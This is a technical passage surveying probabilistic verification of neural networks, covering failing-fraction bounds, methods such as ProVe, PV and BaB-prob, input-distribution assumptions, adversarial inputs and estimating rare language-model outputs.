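On a harder robot navigation task, the agents collided in 1% to 2% of ordinary tests and in 17% to 23% of tests that started near their own failures. When four of the agents started near the failures of the fifth, they collided in only 1% to 3% of tests, so the failures depend on the particular network rather than on starting points that are difficult for any agent.

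Corsi and colleagues conclude that verification can efficiently find failing inputs that extensive random sampling cannot, but their random sampling consisted of running episodes. If 0.05% of the verified region fails, 10,000 uniform draws from that region have a better than 99% chance of including at least one failure. A million draws would include about 500 failures and give the failure rate to within about 9% of its value at 95% confidence. That is precise enough to show whether undecided boxes make up a large part of ProVe's figure.

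## From share of volume to probability of failure in use

A failing fraction gives every part of the region equal weight, but a deployed model meets some inputs far more often than others. If p(x) is the probability density of the inputs that arrive in the region X, then

probability of failure = integral of p(x) over the failing set

For uniformly distributed inputs, p(x) is 1/vol(X) everywhere, and the integral equals the failing fraction. For other distributions, the integral can be larger or smaller than that fraction. The example network fails on 9.375% of the unit square, but it fails every time if both inputs always fall between 0.75 and 1, and never if both always stay below 0.5.

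The integral also covers only inputs inside the region. For example, a rule about obstacles close on the right applies only when there is such an obstacle. If there is one in 2% of a robot's decisions, and the robot breaks the rule in at most 10% of those cases, it breaks the rule in at most 0.2% of all its decisions.

### Is the violation rate an upper bound on real failures?

In their 2021 paper on ProVe, Corsi and colleagues call the violation rate an upper bound on the actual probability of failure. They support this with two plots for CartPole, a simulated task in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. One plot shows how often each state occurred in 10,000 episodes, and the other shows the states in which ProVe found violations. The violations lie among states that the controller rarely visits.

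This holds for one controller and one property. A robot that follows walls spends most of its time close to obstacles, and if its failures lie there, the violation rate will understate how often it fails. The example network with both inputs above 0.75 is an extreme case. Even with uniform inputs, the claim would not hold if the violation rate left out undecided boxes.

The same paper compares violation rates with estimated collisions for six aircraft collision-avoidance models. The violation rates cover two rules, "never turn left if an intruder is close on the left" and its mirror image.

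| Violation rate (approximate) | Estimated collisions | Collisions divided by violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14.21% | 0.28 |
| 40% | 9.34% | 0.23 |
| 30% | 8.22% | 0.27 |
| 20% | 5.04% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 3.71% | 0.37 |
| 5% | 0.72% | 0.14 |

The two figures put the models in the same order, with a correlation of about 0.98, which is encouraging for choosing among models trained in the same way. But Corsi and colleagues picked these six from a larger group for their evenly spaced violation rates, and the last column varies too much to convert one rate into the other. The collision figures also come from comparing each model's actions with the correct ones in a dataset of safety-critical situations, not from flights, and that dataset has its own mix of inputs.

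A seventh model in the table is a counterexample to the claim if "failure" means a collision. It satisfies all 15 standard ACAS properties, so its violation rate is zero, but its estimated collision rate is 0.56%. Some collisions therefore occur without violating any of these properties, and a bound on violations does not account for them.

### A conversion that holds

A failing fraction does give an upper bound on the failure probability if the inputs aren't too concentrated. Suppose their density is nowhere more than M times the uniform density. Replacing p(x) in the integral with its largest possible value, M/vol(X), gives

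probability of failure ≤ M × failing fraction ≤ M × sound upper bound

With M = 2, the example network fails with probability at most 2 × 9.375% = 18.75%. Using only the upper bound of 14.0625% from interval propagation on the 8-by-8 grid gives 28.125% instead. Reducing the factor M requires knowing more about the distribution, because a density of twice uniform on the failing set, with the remaining probability spread over the rest of the square, gives a failure probability of exactly 18.75%. For inputs spread evenly over the corner square above 0.75, M is 16 and the bound is 150%, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 100%.

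Similarly, if the input density is everywhere at least m times the uniform density, the failure probability is at least m times any sound lower bound on the share of volume where the model fails.

M tends to be very large when there are many inputs. If the inputs are independent, their factors multiply, so five inputs with a factor of 2 each give M = 32, and ten give 1,024. A bell-shaped input whose standard deviation is a tenth of its interval has a peak density of about four times the uniform density. Five such inputs give M ≈ 1,000, so the bound is useful only if the failing fraction is below 0.1%.

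Some distributions have no finite M. If the example's output must stay strictly below 2, only the corner (1, 1) fails, so the failing fraction is zero. But if both sensors get stuck at their maximum reading in 1% of cases, the network fails at least 1% of the time.

Data alone can't establish M either, because a narrow peak in the density can lie between the recorded inputs. M has to come from knowledge of how the inputs arise, such as the noise specification of a sensor.

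M only has to bound the density where the model might fail, so the bound on failure probability can be much tighter. In the earlier example of non-uniform sampling, each input is the average of two uniform random numbers. The density peaks at four times uniform in the middle of the square, and using that peak as M gives a bound of 4 × 14.0625% = 56.25%. But in the nine boxes that interval propagation left undecided or labelled failing on the 8-by-8 grid, the density is at most 1.5 times uniform, which lowers the bound to 21.1%.

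### Adding up probabilities instead of volumes

If the distribution is known, there is no need for M. Each box has a probability as well as a volume, and a program can add up the probabilities:

lower bound = probability of the failing boxes

upper bound = probability of the failing and undecided boxes

For the distribution just described, the three failing boxes have a combined probability of 9/1024 and the six undecided ones 54/1024. The failure probability therefore lies between 0.87% and 6.16%, and its exact value is 11/384, or about 2.9%. The labels of the boxes don't depend on the distribution, so a program that has saved them can compute bounds for a new distribution without running the verifier again. But the bounds may be loose if the earlier run put its smallest boxes where the new distribution has little probability.

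Boetius and colleagues built this idea into the splitting process. Their program, PV, splits boxes and labels them with linear bounds, as described earlier, but each round it takes the undecided boxes with the highest probability, because settling them would tighten the probability bounds most. If a box stays undecided, PV splits it along the input for which a quick interval calculation predicts the largest improvement.

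PV can use any distribution for which the probability of a box has a formula. This includes independent inputs with standard distributions, mixtures of these, and Bayesian networks, which build a joint distribution from the probability of each variable given a few others. Correlated Gaussian inputs have no such formula, so Boetius and colleagues start from independent Gaussians and add a linear layer in front of the network to correlate them. PV can also handle unbounded inputs by cutting them first at zero and then at 1, 2, 4 and so on, until the unbounded piece has too little probability to matter.

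The bounds are sound in exact arithmetic. Boetius and colleagues also prove that the bounds converge to the true probability if outputs exactly on the limit have probability zero and the cutting rule keeps shortening every side of the boxes. The rule used in the experiments doesn't meet the second condition, but a variant that regularly cuts the longest side does, and it performs about as well.

The ACAS Xu experiments used uniformly distributed inputs, so their results bound the fraction of the input volume that violates property φ2.

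| Network | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% |
| 4.9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% |
| 5.8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% |

Each of these intervals contains the corresponding value from ProVe_SLR (1.43%, 0.15% and 2.2%), which took between 4.5 and 12.5 hours to compute. For two of the three networks, PV's sound upper bound after ten seconds was lower than the randomised upper bound that ε-ProVe computed in about a minute.

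The tests with non-uniform inputs concern fairness. The property requires the network to output "yes" for one group of people at least 80% as often as for another. PV bounds the probabilities involved and then bounds their ratio. If the first group's rate is between 40% and 44% and the second's is between 50% and 54%, the ratio lies between 0.74 and 0.88. This range includes 0.8, so PV can't yet tell whether the property holds. Once PV has narrowed the rates to 42% to 43% and 51% to 52%, the ratio is at least 0.807, which proves the property.

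On an older set of such problems with two or three inputs, PV took a median of 4 seconds, compared with 44 for the earlier program FairSquare. Boetius and colleagues then made a harder set from US census data, with a Bayesian network as the input distribution. PV solved the problems with up to seven inputs in less than 30 minutes each, but didn't finish the one with eight inputs within an hour.

### Letting samples place the cuts

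Li and colleagues try to reach large settled boxes with fewer cuts. Their method is for Gaussian inputs, and its boxes, called probabilistic hulls, line up with the axes of the Gaussian, so a standard formula gives their probability. The method takes the undecided hull with the highest probability and samples points inside it. If some are safe and some fail, it keeps mainly those whose outputs are close to the limit. It then fits a regression tree, which uses a sequence of threshold cuts to separate high outputs from low ones, and each leaf becomes a new hull. CROWN then labels the new hulls.

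The samples affect only where the cuts fall, so the interval is sound. A Gaussian has no outer limit, so the program analyzes only a large box that holds more than 99.999% of the probability. The interval stays sound because the remaining probability counts as neither safe nor failing, which widens the interval slightly.

Li and colleagues argue that the total undecided probability eventually falls below any chosen threshold. They adapt a standard proof, but don't show that cuts chosen from samples will keep shrinking the hulls in every direction. In their experiments, they also used a looser stopping rule based on the largest undecided hull instead of the total, so many small hulls can remain. At the threshold of 0.001 used for one benchmark, 650 hulls of about that size could leave 65% of the probability undecided.

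On nine ACAS Xu networks, the gap between the bounds was 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points after 47 to 386 seconds. ProbStar, an earlier method that follows sets of inputs through the network's linear pieces, left a gap of 4.6 to 12.0 points. For network 1.6, the new method's lower bound on the probability of a safe output was 98.47%. These figures can't be compared with those for PV, because the inputs are Gaussian and the rule as printed makes an output unsafe when "clear of conflict" has the lowest score, whereas φ2 makes it unsafe when that score is the highest.

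On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the gap ranged from 8 to 65 points. A 65-point interval is useless for approving the controller, though ProbStar's intervals were wider, at 36 to 83 points.

Li and colleagues also report that plain branch and bound timed out after two hours on all nine ACAS Xu networks. They attribute that method to Boetius and colleagues, but the version they ran always cuts the longest side and lacks the cutting rule that made PV fast. The comparison therefore shows that choosing cuts well helps, but not whether their program is better than PV.

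### Splitting on neurons

Images have too many inputs for box splitting, so Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, split on neurons instead. Their question is whether the output is safe with a probability of at least η. For each combination of on and off states, the program computes linear bounds on the output and on the neurons it has split. It then calculates two probabilities:

- For the lower bound, it counts only inputs that, according to the linear bounds, certainly belong to this combination and certainly give a safe output.
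- For the upper bound, it counts all inputs that might do both.

PREMAP's neuron splits lacked this cautious treatment. The program adds up the bounds over all combinations. If the totals don't settle the answer, it takes the combination with the widest gap between its bounds and splits it on another neuron.

Wang and Tsiotras prove that the method is sound and, for ReLU networks, complete. A network has finitely many neurons, and once the program has fixed all of them, the linear bounds are exact and the two probabilities are equal. In the example network, one split is enough, and it only remains to find the probability of the two triangles.

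That last step is difficult with many inputs, because computing the probability of a polytope in hundreds of dimensions takes a long time, even for a Gaussian. The experiments therefore estimated these probabilities by random sampling, so the published results are randomised, with a stated confidence above 99.99% on nearly all problems.

The table shows how many problems PV and the better of two versions of BaB-prob each settled within two minutes on benchmarks from the 2025 verification competition with Gaussian noise added to the inputs.

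| Benchmark | Inputs | PV | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearize-NN | 4 | 100% | 95% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92.5% | 48.4% |
| SafeNLP | 30 | 41.5% | 99.8% |
| ReLU-splitter (digits) | 784 | 18.8% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 3,072 | 7% | 57% |

Splitting on inputs usually works better with about five inputs, and splitting on neurons with 30 or more. BaB-prob also did better on one set of control tasks with two to five inputs, at 100% against 91.7%. On the photographs, an older method that computes linear bounds once and never splits already settled 49%, so splitting added only eight percentage points.

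Plain sampling solves these problems easily. They require that at least 95% of randomly perturbed copies of an image pass. If 180 such copies all pass, one can be 99.99% confident that the requirement is met, and the test takes a fraction of a second. As long as BaB-prob estimates its probabilities by sampling, its answer has the same kind of guarantee. The splitting will be worth the extra computation once someone can compute the polytope probabilities with a guaranteed bound on the error.

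### When the distribution is uncertain

Every method in the last three subsections proves a result about an explicitly specified distribution. The census result, for instance, holds for people drawn from the fitted Bayesian network, which only approximates the population.

The bound can be corrected if the error in the assumed distribution has a known limit. Let D be the largest difference between the probabilities that the assumed and real distributions give to the same set of inputs. The real failure probability is then at most the computed bound plus D. When failures are rare, D quickly becomes the larger term. If D is one percentage point, a bound of 0.29% becomes 1.29%. The multiplication rule often gives a tighter bound in such cases. If no input is more than three times as likely in use as under the assumed distribution, 0.29% becomes 0.87%.

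Models that control something pose a further problem because their actions determine which inputs they receive next. In their survey of verification for reinforcement learning, Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can be robust at every step and still end in an accident, because small errors accumulate. Retraining can also change the inputs a model receives. Corsi and colleagues report that in the last stage of the 2021 training runs, the agents learned shorter paths and took more dangerous actions, and their violation rates rose. An input distribution recorded from an earlier version of the agents would no longer have been accurate.

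Failures also accumulate over a long run. A robot that makes 1,000 decisions per trip, each with a failure probability of at most 0.01%, has at least one failure on at most 10% of its trips. The 10% is the sum of the 1,000 individual bounds, and it holds even if the decisions aren't independent. But the 0.01% bound has to hold for the distribution of inputs at each step, including inputs that result from earlier mistakes.

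Multi-step verification does not require a recorded distribution because it models the environment and tracks the set of reachable states over time. According to Marzari and colleagues, the computed sets become looser as the time horizon grows, and these methods have no standard benchmarks. They list the probabilities of rare events over long horizons as an open problem.

### When someone chooses the input

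An adversary who can choose any input in the region will make the model fail if they can find a failing input. The size of the failing set then affects only how hard the search is, and sometimes it barely affects that. If the example network's output must stay at or below 1.999, the failing fraction is 3.75 × 10^−7, or about one random input in 2.7 million. But an adversary who repeatedly changes the inputs in the direction that raises the output will reach the corner (1, 1) from any starting point.

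When an attacker chooses the inputs, an ordinary proof that no input fails is more useful than a small upper bound on the failing volume. Even an upper bound of zero doesn't rule out an attack, because a single failing point has no volume, and an attacker needs only one.

Many attackers can only make small changes to an input that arises naturally. The relevant quantity is then the probability that such an input lies close enough to the failing set for the attacker to push it in. The failing fraction is a worse guide to this probability when failures are rarer. Suppose the attacker can change each of the example's inputs by up to 0.05 without leaving the square. With the original limit of 1.5, the attacker can cause a failure from 13.4% of the square, compared with the failing fraction of 9.4%. With the limit of 1.999, the attacker can cause a failure from about 0.26% of the square, almost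 7,000 times the failing fraction of 3.75 × 10^−7.

A verifier can get a sound upper bound on this larger share by checking a slightly enlarged version of each box. If the enlarged box contains no failing input, no input in the original box is vulnerable. The bound is the total probability of the remaining boxes.

### Images and language models

The image results above each concern noise around a single picture, and the noise is very weak. In the tests on handwritten digits, Wang and Tsiotras chose Gaussian noise that stays within a ball of radius 0.02 with a probability of 99.7%. If the noise is equal in all 784 pixels and the pixels run from 0 to 1, its standard deviation is about 0.0007 per pixel, roughly a sixth of the smallest brightness step an ordinary image file can store. Even so, BaB-prob settled only 57% of the cases within two minutes on the largest fully connected digit classifier,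 which has ten hidden layers of 1,024 neurons.

A bound on the probability that a model fails on the pictures a camera will take would need a formula for the distribution of those pictures, and nobody has one. But testing the model on a random sample of real pictures gives a randomised bound, as long as the camera's surroundings stay the same.

A uniform distribution makes no sense for language models. A vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10^94 sequences of 20 pieces, and almost all of them are gibberish, so the share that leads to a bad answer has little to do with the prompts people write. The networks are also harder to bound. Marzari and colleagues explain that transformers contain operations that aren't piecewise linear and work on inputs of varying length, and in 2026 they still describe verifying such models as an open problem. The one sound method for transformers in their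 overview checks robustness but doesn't measure how much of a region fails. The SafeNLP benchmark in the table involves text, but its classifiers are small and receive each sentence as 30 numbers, and the noise is added to those numbers, not to the words.

Gross and colleagues' proofs of accuracy, described earlier, are sound but cover only tiny transformers.

So far, researchers have estimated the probabilities of rare language model outputs without guarantees. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared two approaches on small transformers in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare output, samples mostly from those, and gives each sample a lower weight to correct for the oversampling. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's next-word scores and uses it to estimate how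 often a rare word would score highest. Both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

With the limit of 1.999, importance sampling can accurately estimate the example network's failing fraction from a few hundred draws. Every failure lies in the corner where both inputs exceed 0.999, so it can sample only there. In that corner, 37.5% of random draws fail, and multiplying that share by the corner's area of one millionth gives the failing fraction. The estimate is reliable only because the linear bounds prove that there are no failures elsewhere. We have no such proof for a language model, and if the search misses a whole type of prompt that triggers the output, the estimate will usually be too low.
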